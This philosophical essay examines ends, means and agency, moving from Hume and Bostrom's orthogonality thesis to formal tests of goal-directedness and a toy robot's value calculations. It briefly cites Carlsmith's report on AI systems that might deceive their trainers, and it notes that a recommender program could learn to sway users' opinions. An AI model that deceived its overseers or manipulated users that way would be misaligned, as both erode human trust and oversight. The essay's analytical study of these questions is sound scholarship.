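Philosophers have mostly approached the distinction by asking what moves a person to act. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), Book 2, Part 3, Section 3, David Hume argues that reason alone never does, and that it "is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions." For example, someone can learn by reasoning that penicillin cures pneumonia, but this moves them to fetch some only if they care about the patient or want something else that a cure would bring.

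Hume thinks a passion can be called unreasonable in only two ways. It may rest on a belief in something that doesn't exist, as when someone wants to drive to a shop for chocolate but an earthquake has destroyed the shop, or it may lead someone to choose steps that won't work. He concludes that it isn't contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of one's finger.

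If Hume is right, wanting and reasoning differ in concept and in causal role. Many philosophers think he is wrong, and that someone who believes an action is good can be moved by that belief alone. This dispute is about how desire relates to reasoning about steps, and doesn't directly concern effectors, since a man with no hands reasons and desires like anyone else.

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) makes a related claim about all possible minds. His orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. For example, an extremely intelligent machine could have the sole final goal of counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. The name comes from picturing intelligence and final goals as axes at right angles on a graph, where each point is a possible agent.

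Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and working out steps to an end. Some philosophers require more than this skill before they call someone "rational". Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his pleasures and pains in the ordinary way, except that he never cares about what will happen to him on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest pain on Wednesday. Parfit considered this irrational. Bostrom takes no side, because the man could still be excellent at planning.

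Hume's theory would support the orthogonality thesis by removing the objection that enough intelligence brings certain beliefs, which then bring certain motives. But Bostrom doesn't rely on Hume. Even if some beliefs motivate people, a machine might have standing desires strong enough to override them, or might become very intelligent without acquiring those beliefs. It might also have a design so alien that nothing in it corresponds to a belief or a desire.

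The words "more or less" cover several exceptions. A very simple system may not have enough memory for a complicated goal. A goal may also have to be connected to how the system makes decisions to count as the system's own, and that takes some processing. An intelligent mind that urgently wanted to be stupid, and could alter itself, might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis also concerns only logical possibility, and Bostrom adds that giving a machine a particular goal could be hard in practice even for someone who knew how to make it intelligent.

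In *Orthogonality Thesis*, Yudkowsky distinguishes a weak claim from a strong one. The weak claim is that arbitrarily intelligent agents with any kind of goal can exist. The strong claim is that building an agent to pursue a goal adds no difficulty beyond that of computing the goal. He imagines an alien offering humanity a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip people make. People would have no special intellectual difficulty working out how to make lots of paperclips. The example shows that the same intelligence can serve a very odd end. It doesn't quite show that a mind could have paperclips as its final end, because the people in the story want the wealth.

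The orthogonality thesis is about intelligence, and does not imply that any end can go with any effectors. To test that further claim, suppose the robot comes in two versions, one with wheels and a gripper and one with wheels only. The machine in the workshop is broken, so the robot without a gripper can't get one. Each version could have reaching room A, B or C as its end, and an engineer could build all six combinations. But only four of the six robots could reach their room, because the version without a gripper can only reach A. Ends and effectors therefore combine more freely if the robot only has to have the end than if it also has to be able to achieve it.

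There is also a limit to how far the means can be reduced. A robot without a gripper can still try to reach B, just as a prisoner can pull at a door that will never open. But if the robot had no effectors at all, its end would have no actions to select and would be hard to tell from an idle wish.

### Ends that depend on means

John Dewey's *Theory of Valuation* (1939) is the best-known attack on treating ends as settled before anyone thinks about means (both steps and tools). In Dewey's view, people form their ends while working out how to achieve them, and revise them as they learn what they would have to do or give up. He retells Charles Lamb's story about the discovery of roast pork. A house burns down with pigs inside. The owners touch the roasted pigs, put their scorched fingers in their mouths and like the taste. From then on they build houses, shut pigs in them and burn the houses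 down. Dewey thinks this would be sensible if people could value an end without regard to how they achieve it.

Dewey also disagrees with desire-based theories about why people act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dewey's Moral Philosophy* explains that such theories treat rest as normal and action as a response to something missing. Dewey observed that children are always in motion, often for no purpose, so he started from impulses instead. People can direct an impulse towards various ends, whereas a desire is defined by the one end it aims at. On this account, children are active before they have ends, and their ends develop out of that activity.

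The pork story makes sense only if we can tell the end from the steps. Burning down a house to cook pork is absurd because an oven would produce the same taste, and the owners also want somewhere to live, so they should keep the end and change the step. Ends and steps also depend on each other in different ways. The price of a ticket may persuade someone to give up a trip, but people don't normally take trips in order to have paid for tickets. Some steps also leave no trace in what they achieve, like scaffolding that the builders take down.

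Dewey is still right that ends change in response to means. Someone who turns the thermostat down after seeing the oil bill has changed the thermostat's end because of what it cost to achieve. The dial still has a different role from the switch, so the distinction between ends and means remains. But this kind of change is a reason not to think of a person's ends as fixed and complete before they have tried anything. It also means that an observer's record of someone's ends can go out of date.

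A more unusual difficulty is that final ends can themselves be useful. In *On the Usefulness of Final Ends*, Frankfurt (2009) distinguishes what is useful for something else from what is desirable in itself, then points out that people need final ends to have anything worth doing. Someone who cared about nothing for its own sake would have no reason to pursue anything, and would be bored and aimless. So a final end seems to be also a means to a life with worthwhile activity in it.

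Schmidtz points out in *Choosing Ends* that people can choose an end for one reason and pursue it for another. In his example, a teenager called Kate wants a career to aim at but doesn't know what to do with her life. She decides to become a surgeon, and in time comes to pursue surgery for its own sake. Schmidtz calls her earlier aim a "maieutic" end, from the Greek for midwifery, because she achieves it by coming to have another end. Once she has settled on surgery, she no longer has to pursue the earlier aim.

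If Kate wants to be a surgeon only for the prestige, she has no reason to go on once she stops caring about prestige. But if she loves surgery, she can forget her teenage search and still have a reason. Schmidtz accepts that some people continue a career merely to keep busy, and says that how often people's reasons change is an empirical question. That they can change is enough to answer the objection. Having surgery as an end is a state of Kate, and it was good for her because it gave her a direction. The end is about performing surgery well, which she may want for its own sake.

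Dancing looks like a harder case, because the dancer's end is to move in a certain way, not to get to the other side of the floor. Schmidtz gives the example of a two-mile run, which someone may do for the sake of being out running, to become healthier, or because it would count as getting some exercise. *Goals and the Structure of Experience* (Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon, 2025) similarly mentions musicians who enjoy the intricate patterns in what they play, and basketball players who enjoy moving in time with their team.

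In such cases the step and the end are the same event, but the effector is still distinct from them. The dancer moves her legs, but her end is a pattern of movement lasting several minutes, which a beginner with healthy legs can fail to achieve. She could use the same legs to kick a ball, so the end can clearly change while the effectors stay the same. Whether the effectors can change while the end stays the same depends on how she would describe what she wants. If she wants to dance, she might do it in a wheelchair, but if she wants these very legs to perform a particular leap, no other effectors will do. An end that refers to particular effectors is therefore an exception to free combination that no engineering can remove.

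### What a goal needs around it

An engineer can change the robot's end by changing one letter in its memory. But the letter is an end only if some part of the robot uses it to choose a direction. A slip of paper inside the casing with "B" written on it wouldn't be an end. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who studies how to understand and direct powerful minds, asks what else a mind must have for something to count as its goal.

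Benson-Tilsen calls the element that specifies a mind's ultimate effects its telopheme, or "goal-sayer", and compares it to a rudder. The telophore, or "goal-bearer", is the smallest set of other elements that together make the telopheme decide those effects. The robot's telophore would include its way of choosing actions, but might not include a map of the building if the robot would reliably learn the layout by exploring. A telophore can also include people. If a human can alter a mind at will, the mind's goal stays in force partly because the human leaves it alone, so the human is part of the telophore. Benson-Tilsen suspects that nearly all minds have a telophore, but thinks that humans don't yet have a telopheme.

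He also gives an example in which the goal seems to lie partly in the effectors. He reaches out and picks some blueberries, and asks where the value he puts on them is located. The circuits that control his hands depend on what his hands are like, his visual system has become good at spotting blueberries, and his memory keeps track of the nearest ones. He thinks that whatever connects him to actual blueberries is part of what makes it blueberries that he values, because he has to know what blueberries are to like them, and he learned that by interacting with them. On this view, his hands and eyes do more than serve a value that lies deeper, though it is natural to describe them that way.

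Benson-Tilsen grants that he would have managed about as well with different hands, provided they were as versatile, so the end passes one half of the swap test. The example shows that a mind needs some way of finding out about a thing before it can have that thing as an end, but not that it needs any particular effectors or must keep the ones it has. Someone who loses the use of their hands can still want blueberries and ask a friend to pick some. Separability of parts is harder to show, since there is no obvious line between liking blueberries and knowing what they are.

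In a later exchange about these terms, Benson-Tilsen says that the concepts don't really work as he laid them out. People can value a process or a property of their own minds, and he thinks such values are as genuine as any others. This blurs the line between a goal and what supports it. Someone may want to make decisions fairly, for example. Fairness, like dancing, then plays two roles, as something they want and as part of how they pursue everything else. We therefore can't divide a person into a complete list of ends and a complete description of the remaining machinery, because fairness belongs in both.

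Asking how to put a goal into an agent suggests that the agent has a slot for one. Joe Carlsmith discusses this "goal slot" picture in *Scheming AIs* (2023), a report on whether AI systems might deceive the people who train them. In this picture, a trained system has general machinery for achieving things, and training only has to change what is in the slot. The alternative is a messier system whose goals are spread over many learned habits and rules of thumb.

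A version of the robot could easily be messy in this way. Suppose trainers reward it for reaching B until it has learned to go to the workshop from the hall and to B from the workshop. There may be no letter B inside it. To give it C as its end, they would have to train it again and might disturb other habits, which would be a reason not to expect separable parts. But the robot would still use its wheels to get to B, and an observer could still check whether it adjusts when someone changes the wheels. Without a slot for the end, replacing B with C is harder, and so is interpreting the result.

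Amir and colleagues give another reason to doubt that goals are separate from everything else. In the usual models, a designer first describes the possible states of the world and then attaches rewards to them. Amir and colleagues propose instead that an agent's goal determines which states it distinguishes. For example, someone who only wants to walk to a park can treat all six routes there as the same, but if they also want coffee on the way, they need to distinguish the routes that pass the café from those that don't.

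In the formal version, an experience is a sequence of actions and observations, and a goal is a ranking of probability distributions over experiences. Distributions with equal rank form one "telic state", from the Greek word for an end. Amir and colleagues take the idea from Dharmakīrti, a Buddhist philosopher of about the seventh century, who held that people group things together when they serve the same purpose. In his view, cups have nothing fundamental in common, but a thirsty person treats them alike because they all hold water.

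The robot has three routes through the building, ending at A, B and C. If its end is B, it can treat the routes to A and C as equivalent, because both are failures. If its end changes to A, the routes to B and C become equivalent. So changing the end could change how the robot represents its world as well as where it goes. This makes it less likely that the end and the robot's picture of its surroundings are separate parts. Ends and effectors still differ, since the doors and wheels work the same way under either grouping. Amir and colleagues say that their framework extends the usual models without contradicting them. They also predict that different hand movements towards the same button should look different in the brain at the level of movement and more alike at higher levels, which is roughly what the experiments with grasping monkeys suggest.

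### The obliqueness thesis

The most sustained argument against orthogonality is Jessica Taylor's essay *The Obliqueness Thesis* (2024). Taylor also rejects the opposite extreme, which she calls diagonality, that final goals converge to a single point as intelligence increases. To her, minds with aims like making paperclips seem possible. She argues that agents don't usually divide into values that stay the same as intelligence grows and beliefs that converge. Much of what is in them is oblique, meaning it depends partly on intelligence and doesn't separate neatly.

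One of Taylor's arguments is that a mind's ends tend to become more consistent as its intelligence rises. An ideal reasoner has coherent probabilities and preferences, but working these out in a complicated world takes far more computation than a weak mind has, while a strong mind has a reason to get rid of incoherent preferences. If it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, someone can keep trading it around the same three options and charge it a little each time. This is a good objection to the claim that all combinations of intelligence and ends are equally easy. But it restricts the form of a mind's ends more than their content, because counting sand is as consistent an aim as helping the sick.

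Taylor also argues that learning can change what an end refers to. People express their ends in terms of the things they believe exist, and more intelligent minds revise those beliefs. Suppose the robot discovers that what it had called room B is really two rooms with a thin wall between them. Its old end doesn't determine which one it should go to. Someone has to translate the end into the new description, and Taylor knows of no satisfactory general way to do so. Translation is easy when the new description only adds detail, but physics has repeatedly replaced old descriptions with new ones whose concepts don't correspond to the old ones.

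Another argument uses a little mathematics. An agent that doesn't know which world w it is in chooses the action a that maximises

Σ P(w) × U(r(a, w))

where P(w) is the probability it gives to each world, r(a, w) is the outcome of the action in that world, and U is how much it values the outcome. Now double the weight of every world in which it rains, rescale the probabilities so that they add up to 1, and halve the value of every outcome in the rain. The doubling and halving cancel out, so the new agent makes the same choices as the old one.

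For example, suppose someone thinks rain and dry weather are equally likely. They value having an umbrella at 6 in the rain and 2 in the dry, and having none at 0 in the rain and 4 in the dry. Taking the umbrella has an expected value of 4, and leaving it has 2. A second person thinks the chance of rain is two thirds and values an umbrella in the rain at only 3, but otherwise has the same values. For them, taking it is worth about 2.7 and leaving it about 1.3. Both people take the umbrella, and they would agree about any other choice whose outcomes had been adjusted in the same way. You can't tell from their choices which of them is more worried about getting wet and which is more convinced that it will rain.

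Taylor infers that if beliefs aren't independent of intelligence, values probably aren't either, though she considers this one of her weaker arguments. The argument shows that an observer can't separate an agent's ends from its beliefs by looking at its choices alone. But the function r, which gives the result of each action in each world, is the same for both people, so the observer can't offset a change in the assumed ends by changing the assumed effectors.

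Taylor adds evidence from people and machines. Human brains don't seem to contain a component for values that is unaffected by reflection and language, and reading moral philosophy can change how someone lives. In machines that search through very many programs, a program found by the search may take over the system and pursue a different goal, so a design that separates goals from beliefs on paper may not keep them separate in practice. Taylor also considers logical induction, a method in which programs bet on mathematical statements and the market prices serve as probabilities. If a statement can be neither proved nor disproved, its probability eventually settles, but logic doesn't determine which number it settles on. Before they settle, these probabilities keep adjusting to one another, so she can't find a part that behaves like a fixed set of values.

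One reader of Taylor's essay objected that people often have goals they can't achieve, so a limited mind could easily have an enormous goal. Taylor replied that a mind needs a certain complexity to hold some values, since animals that can't do mathematics won't value mathematical beauty. Bostrom's exception for complicated motives in simple systems already allows for this. Another reader argued that the weak form survives, because some path of learning should lead an arbitrarily intelligent agent to any coherent goal that fits reality closely enough. Taylor's arguments seem much stronger against the idea that every combination of intelligence and goals is equally natural than against the idea that a very wide range of combinations is possible.

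### Verdicts on the four claims

An end and a means are different concepts. Even the best counterexamples, such as dancing and deciding fairly, are cases where one thing is both an end and a means, and we need both concepts to describe them.

Ends and means also play different causal roles in anything that passes the swap test. The thermostat, the kettle disc and the robot pass, and the grasping experiments give good evidence that monkeys' near goals do too. The clockwork car and the stone don't, so an observer has to check each case. The claim about causal roles matters most for goods and power, because both require that a mind's end can stay the same while its means or circumstances change.

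An observer shouldn't assume that a mind's ends and means are in separable parts. A thermostat with a dial has a separate part for setting the target temperature, while the metal disc that switches off a kettle has its target built into the same piece that does the switching. Human brains seem to mix goals with beliefs and skills, and a machine that learned by trial and error may do the same.

Very many ends could be combined with a high level of intelligence, subject to Bostrom's exceptions, but they are probably not all equally easy to build. Most ends could also be combined with most effectors, provided the mind has some. The exceptions are ends that refer to particular effectors, like the dancer's leap. In every case, a mind could have an end without being able to achieve it.

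## How to judge whether a system is an agent

A thermostat has an end and a distinct means to it, but many people would hesitate to call it an agent. In a very broad sense, anything that changes something else is an agent, including a river that wears away its bank. Philosophers usually use the word more narrowly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency*, the standard view is that an agent is a being that can act intentionally, meaning that its desires, beliefs and intentions cause its actions in the right way. If someone turns on a light and alerts a burglar they didn't know about, they turn on the light intentionally but alert the burglar by accident.

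On this view, the end is what the agent desires, and the means is the step the agent believes will achieve it, such as flipping a light switch. The view is hard to apply to animals and machines, because philosophers disagree about which of them have beliefs and desires. Donald Davidson, whose work is the basis of the standard view, thought that only beings with language have them. Several recent proposals avoid this dispute by relying on what a system does, or would do under different conditions.

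### Changing what actions lead to

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton et al., 2022) defines an agent roughly as something that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would choose another price if it learned that customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that is just the right size to block a pipe would stay the same size if the pipe were wider. The rock may stop the water as well as a plug would, but stopping water isn't why it has that size.

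To run the test, an observer changes what a system's actions lead to, gives the system a chance to find out, and sees whether it acts differently. Suppose the robot's end is room B, and it always leaves the workshop by the left-hand door. An engineer then rebuilds the passages so that the left-hand door leads to C and the right-hand door to B, and corrects the map in the robot's memory. A robot that plans from the map will now go right, while one that follows fixed instructions, "go to the workshop, then left", will end up in C. The two robots behaved identically before the change, but only the one that plans is an agent on this definition.

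The thermostat isn't an agent in Kenton's sense, because it doesn't adapt when its actions have different effects. If someone replaces the heater with a cooler and leaves the wiring alone, the thermostat will switch the cooler on when the room is cold, making the room even colder. It passed the earlier swap test because replacing its switch with another that does the same job doesn't change what switching on leads to. So a mind can have distinct ends and means without being an agent in this sense.

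Kenton and colleagues add that the designers would have built the thermostat differently if they had known about the cooler, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. They make a similar point about a program that learns by trial and error. The training process would produce a different policy in a different world, but the finished policy usually wouldn't adapt after training. In their view, simple agents often owe much of their goal-directedness to whatever made them. This seems right about the thermostat, though it means that an observer can't classify the device without knowing how it was made.

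Other definitions depend only on the system itself, not on how it came about. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) tests whether an observer can consistently interpret a machine's internal states as beliefs about a world it can't fully see, and the machine as solving a decision problem in that world. Even a machine with no outputs can be interpreted as influencing its surroundings, but these "actions" exist only in the interpretation, so the machine would have no means in the sense used here.

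*Agency as a functional kind* (2026), an article in the philosophy journal *Mind & Language*, argues that the essential property of an agent is its ability to model what would happen if it took various actions. This is stricter than Kenton's definition in one way. A third robot, for example, might have no map and just repeat whatever has worked before. After the engineer's visit, it would reach C several times, gradually lose its habit of going left, and start going right. It would have adapted its policy, but it may never have modelled the result of either choice.

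### The causal graph

Kenton and colleagues turn their definition into a procedure, which they illustrate with a mouse on ice. The mouse starts in the middle of three squares and chooses left or right. It moves the way it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the opposite way. The cheese is in the right-hand square with probability 0.9 and in the left-hand square with probability 0.1. The graph has three variables:

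D → X → U

D is the mouse's decision, X is where it ends up, and U is its utility, which is 1 if it gets the cheese and 0 if not. If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. If it chooses left, the probability is 0.3. These numbers reverse if most of the cheese is moved to the left, or if the ice becomes so slippery that the mouse usually goes the wrong way. A mouse that has had time to learn about either change should switch to choosing left.

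To represent this, each variable gets a second node for its mechanism, the rule by which it depends on its causes. The mechanism of X is the chance of slipping, the mechanism of U is the chance that the cheese is on the right, and the mechanism of D is the mouse's policy. The procedure then has four steps:

1. Choose the variables, and find ways to measure and set both the variables and their mechanisms.
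2. Take two nodes, hold all the others fixed, and vary one of the two. If the other changes, draw an arrow to it from the node you varied. Repeat this for every pair, in both directions.
3. For each arrow between mechanisms, find out whether the response depends on further effects. Call the arrow "terminal" if it remains when the variable at its start can no longer affect anything else, but disappears when the variable at its end can no longer affect anything else.
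4. Label a variable a decision if a terminal arrow runs into its mechanism, and a utility if a terminal arrow runs out of its mechanism. Decisions and utilities that these arrows connect belong to the same agent.

Step 2 draws arrows to the mouse's policy from both the ice and the cheese. Suppose the experimenters hand out cheese regardless of where the mouse ends up. The mouse then no longer has a reason to care how slippery the ice is, so the arrow from the ice isn't terminal. The arrow from the cheese is terminal, because nothing in the graph depends on U and because the mouse would stop adapting to the cheese if its choice had no effect on where it went. D is therefore a decision and U a utility. In the terms used here, D is how the mouse sets its effectors, U records whether it has achieved its end, and being in the right-hand square is an intermediate end.

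Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure recovers the correct graph under certain assumptions. Every agent has to respond optimally to every change, and never switch between equally good policies without a reason. The experimenter has to be able to impose any fixed relation between a variable and its causes. Real mice and laboratories don't meet these conditions. Under weaker assumptions the procedure can still find the decisions, but it may also label other things as decisions. It can also miscount agents, since it treats a person and a robot assistant as one agent if they have exactly the same utility.

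The procedure can still correct mistakes in reasoning about real systems. Some researchers had proposed that a program recommending articles should aim for the clicks predicted by a model of the user, rather than the user's actual clicks, so that it would have no incentive to change the user's opinions. Kenton and colleagues point out that developers often build such models from records of how people responded to past recommendations. If people became easier to sway, the model would change, and so would the program's policy. The program would then be influencing opinions in a goal-directed way, even though the original diagram did not show this.

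### Scoring how well an end predicts conduct

A test with only two results is awkward for a mouse that goes towards the cheese most of the time. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, propose a score instead. It measures how much better an observer can predict a system's actions by supposing that it pursues a certain end than by supposing that it acts at random:

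score = the expected total, over all decisions, of log(probability that the end-based prediction gives the action taken) − log(probability that random choice gives it)

In making the end-based prediction, the observer doesn't assume that the system is good at achieving its end. For each possible level of success, the observer finds the policy that succeeds to that degree and is otherwise as random as it can be. The score uses whichever of these policies best predicts the system's behavior.

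In an example from MacDermott and colleagues, there is no ice and a mouse can see whether the cheese is on the left or the right. If it goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best end-based prediction gives an average log probability of −0.50, using natural logarithms. Assuming that the mouse chooses at random gives −0.69, so its score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, and one that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because it isn't avoiding the cheese by accident. They note that a minus sign could mark such cases.

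It is risky to compare scores from different tasks. A robot that always goes to A makes one choice between two options, so it scores 0.69 for A. A robot that always goes to B makes two such choices, so it scores 1.39 for B. The second score is twice as high because the observer has twice as much evidence, not because the second robot is twice as much of an agent.

MacDermott and colleagues also tried the measure on a simulated agent crossing a windy grid beside a cliff. When they made the agent choose at random more often, its score for the intended goal fell from 2.4 almost to zero. In another experiment, they gave the agent the best possible policy but enlarged the goal from one square to four. The score fell from 37.8 to 18.9, because reaching an easier goal is weaker evidence of trying to reach it. They then had a program search for the goal that best predicted the agent's behaviour,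 and the score for that goal stayed between about 32 and 35 as the intended goal grew. The agent always headed for the nearest part of the intended goal, so it behaved like an agent that wanted only that part.

The score is always zero for an end that the system can't affect. This rules out a mouse that "wants" sunshine, but it also gives a prisoner pulling at an immovable door a score of zero for escaping. The prisoner does have escape as an end, so a low score may mean only that the evidence is missing. Anything that acts predictably gets the highest possible score if its actions themselves count as the "end". MacDermott and colleagues therefore see little point in scoring a language model with respect to the text it produces. An observer should consider possible ends beyond the system's own actions, such as which room the robot reaches.

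Unlike Kenton's test, the score doesn't require separate nodes for mechanisms. MacDermott and colleagues consider this an advantage, because under Kenton's test, whether a mouse counts as an agent can depend on whether someone has drawn those nodes. But the score describes a system only in the conditions where the observer has studied it. The robot that plans from a map and the robot that follows a list both score 1.39 for B until the engineer rebuilds the passages. Recalculating the score after changing what the actions do would distinguish the robots. MacDermott and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches in this way but leave it to future work.

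### Dividing agency into parts

Both tests give one answer for the whole system. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) divides agency into three parts, each of which comes in degrees. Affordances are the actions a system can take and the changes it can make by taking them. Goal-directedness is preferring one outcome to another when all else is equal. Intelligence includes knowledge and the ability to reason with it.

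Ends belong to goal-directedness and means to affordances, but affordances also depend on the world, so a strong man locked in a cell has lost most of his. Bengio and colleagues say that a person with locked-in syndrome, who is conscious but almost completely paralysed, has no affordances however intelligent they are. This is slightly too strong, since many people with the condition can communicate by moving their eyes.

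Rating each part separately is useful for systems high on one and low on another. A chess program has the goal of winning, but it can only make moves in a game. Bengio and colleagues argue that a language model trained purely to match the distribution of human text has no goals, although further training usually gives it some, and even without it, a surrounding program can use the model to pursue a goal. They propose building very intelligent systems with no goals and few affordances, because they think an AI agent is dangerous only if it has all three parts.

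A finer division separates goals, the capacity to carry them out, awareness of the situation, and planning. The capacity to carry out goals includes more than effectors, since it can also include tools, money and employees. These four parts can belong to different people or machines. When a doctor treats a patient in a coma according to the patient's known wishes, the goals are the patient's and the other three parts are the doctor's. In the robot's building, a caretaker could choose the room, a computer in another city could hold the map and plan the route, and the machine in the hall could roll where the computer sent it.

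If the boundary includes all of this, the system is an agent in Kenton's sense. The machine in the hall is not an agent on its own, because it follows the same commands whatever their results. The computer would change its plans if the passages changed, but it gets a new end with each request. Whether it also has ends of its own is a separate question, as it is for a financial adviser who earns commission. Parts that developed together may also work better than parts from different sources, because what a mind needs to notice depends on what it is trying to do.

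Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, list seven capacities: representing the environment, having goals, forming expectations, making decisions, planning, learning, and doing these things without outside control. A system's "agential profile" is how much it has of each. A sponge larva can swim towards light, dodge threats and find a place to settle on a reef, but it can't plan. Chai and Railton compare it with a robot vacuum cleaner that maps a room and starts up when it detects dust, and see little reason to deny that both are agents of a limited kind. A grain of sand may move along the same path as the larva, but it doesn't use information about its surroundings to get anywhere. They also note that people still set most of the goals of AI agents. That lowers an agent's autonomy, but it doesn't mean that the agent has no goals.

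### The intentional stance

The idea behind MacDermott's score comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. *Grokking the Intentional Stance* (jbkjr, 2021) summarises his account of three ways to predict what something will do. In the physical stance, we use the laws of nature, for example to calculate how a rock will slide down a slope. In the design stance, we assume that a thing will work as its makers intended, which is how most people predict what their computers will do. In the intentional stance, we treat a thing as rational, work out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and predict that it will act accordingly.

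For Dennett, having beliefs and desires is just being reliably predictable from the intentional stance. He imagines Martians so intelligent that they can predict people particle by particle, and so need to ascribe beliefs to us no more than we need to ascribe them to a thermostat. But they would miss the real patterns that make the stance work for us. The stance also fits some systems much more closely than others. If someone connected a thermostat's control to a water tank, its "belief" that the room is too cold would become a belief that the water is too low. A system with many senses and many ways of acting is much harder to reinterpret.

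jbkjr concludes that there is no fact about whether a system is an agent apart from some observer's best way of predicting it. Many philosophers disagree, and hold that beliefs and desires have to be actual states inside the system. Chris Leong, commenting on the essay, gave the example of a metal ball that seems to move with a purpose because a magnet is controlling it. An observer who saw only the ball might predict it very well by giving it goals, but those goals would belong to whoever held the magnet. In that case the observer has drawn the line in the wrong place, and an experiment on the ball's effectors would show this.

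Rohin Shah, who works on AI safety, raised a more practical objection. People who argue that AI could be dangerous usually predict that a system will do something new and harmful because it is an agent with the wrong goal. If "agent" means only that goals have predicted the system's behaviour well so far, calling it an agent gives no reason to expect goals to predict its behaviour in new kinds of situation. Shah thinks the prediction of harm needs further support, for example from how the system works inside, past trends, or what its training tends to produce. jbkjr replied that the definition could also require the predictions to hold in new situations, but agreed that this takes extra assumptions about the system. Shah accepted this answer.

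The robot following its list shows that Shah is right. If we treat it as wanting B, we correctly predict every move it makes until the passages change, and then we predict the wrong door. The stance is also harder to use on unfamiliar machines than on people, because we can guess in advance that most people want food, comfort and safety.

### Whether agency depends on a frame

Kenton and colleagues accept that their results depend on which variables the observer includes. If the robot always goes to B but the observer's graph includes nothing beyond the workshop, being in the workshop will look like the robot's end. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that every judgement about agency depends on such choices, which together make up a "reference frame". They start from four conditions: an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal,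 and adapts what it does to pursue that goal.

They argue that each condition depends on the frame. The physicist Niels Bohr noted that a stick in someone's hand can count as part of the person or part of the world, depending on what the person is doing. Whether a system is the source of an action depends on the choice of causal variables. As for goals, an observer could say that a rock aims to convince everyone that it is a rock, and a reward of zero for everything is consistent with any behaviour. A policy that gives a fixed action for each input is adaptive if any change in output counts as adaptation, but not if only a change in the policy does.

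The argument about goals is weaker than it looks. A reward of zero everywhere is consistent with any behaviour, so it doesn't help predict behaviour and scores zero on MacDermott's measure. The rock's supposed aim of being a rock also scores zero, because nothing the rock does affects whether it is a rock. Abel and colleagues could correctly reply that preferring ends that predict well is itself part of a frame, but this preference isn't arbitrary for someone who wants to know what a thing will do next.

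Abel and colleagues describe their argument as purely philosophical and leave open how to choose a frame. Their main claim still seems correct, so anyone who calls something an agent should say where its boundary is, which variables they considered and what counts as adapting. Given these choices, the tests can have definite results, much as a train has a definite speed relative to the track. Two frames can also be accurate at once. Kenton and colleagues describe a learning program in which one part chooses actions and another predicts how much reward they will bring. A detailed graph shows these parts as two agents with different utilities, while a coarser graph shows them as one agent that seeks reward.

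### Five systems compared

The table applies the tests to five systems, assuming that the robot plans from a map and that the chess program searches ahead using the rules.

| System | Does it act differently if its actions have different effects? (Kenton and colleagues) | Does an end predict its conduct? (MacDermott and colleagues) | Affordances, goals and intelligence (Bengio and colleagues) | Is the intentional stance useful? |
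|---|---|---|---|---|
| River | No | Yes, if "getting lower" counts as an end and directions count as options | Large effects, no goals, no intelligence | No, physics does better |
| Thermostat | Not by itself, but yes with its designers included | Yes, a room at 20 degrees | One switch, one goal, almost no intelligence | Slightly, but knowing its design works as well |
| Robot | Yes, once its map is correct | Yes, with a score of 1.39 for room B | Wheels and perhaps a gripper, one goal, some planning | Yes |
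| Chess program | Yes, if someone gives it the new rules | Yes, winning | Legal moves only, one goal, great skill at one game | Yes, it is easier than tracing the program |
| Language model with tools | Yes, if it reads about the change and takes it into account | Possibly, for results such as a finished task, but not usefully for its own text | Many actions, goals from training and instructions, broad knowledge | Often, but less reliably in new situations |

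One way to test whether the river is an agent is to change only where one branch ends up, so that it runs into a desert instead of the sea, and leave the ground at the fork alone. The water divides at the fork just as before. Digging a channel beside the river makes the water change course, which may look like adapting, but this is a less fair test because the digging also changes the slope that pushes the water.

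The language model is the hardest to classify. Suppose it reads a notice that the command for deleting a file now sends the file to a colleague, and it stops using the command. Its internal settings haven't changed, so one could say that a fixed policy has received a new input. One could also treat the notice as information about how the world works, and say that the model's policy for using the command has changed. The second description is more useful to someone deciding which tools to give the model, because it covers what the model will do when the tools change.

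Some states can be good for a thing that passes none of these tests. A shut window in January is good for the thermostat, even though the thermostat by itself fails Kenton's test. Agency matters more for predicting whether a mind will act to bring such a state about.

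## How to tell which states are goods for a mind

An observer can calculate how much a state, such as having the window shut in January, helps a mind reach its end, or whether it helps at all. First fix the end, by saying which states pay a reward and how much. Then fix the means, by listing what the mind can do in each state and where each action leads. Next, work out the value of the state. Finally, subtract whatever reward the state itself pays. The remainder is how far the state is a good:

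G(s) = V(s) − r(s)

Here V(s) is the value of state s and r(s) is the reward for being in s, so G(s) is the part of the value that comes from future rewards.

### The calculation for the robot

The robot in the building with one-way doors has room B as its end and a discount factor of 0.9. The workshop is one move from B, so its value is 0.9. The hall is two moves away, so its value is 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81. Neither place gives any reward itself, so both values come entirely from future reward. Rooms A and C have no exits and are worth 0. Room B is worth 1, but all of that is its own reward, and subtracting it leaves 0. B is the robot's end, but it isn't a good in this sense, because being there doesn't help the robot achieve anything later.

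| State | Value for end B | Reward the state pays for end B | Good for end B | Good for end A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hall | 0.81 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.9 |
| Workshop | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Room A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Room B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Room C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last column shows what happens if the robot's end is room A instead. The workshop drops from 0.9 to 0, because the robot can't get back from there to the hall. The workshop still contains the same machine and the same two doors.

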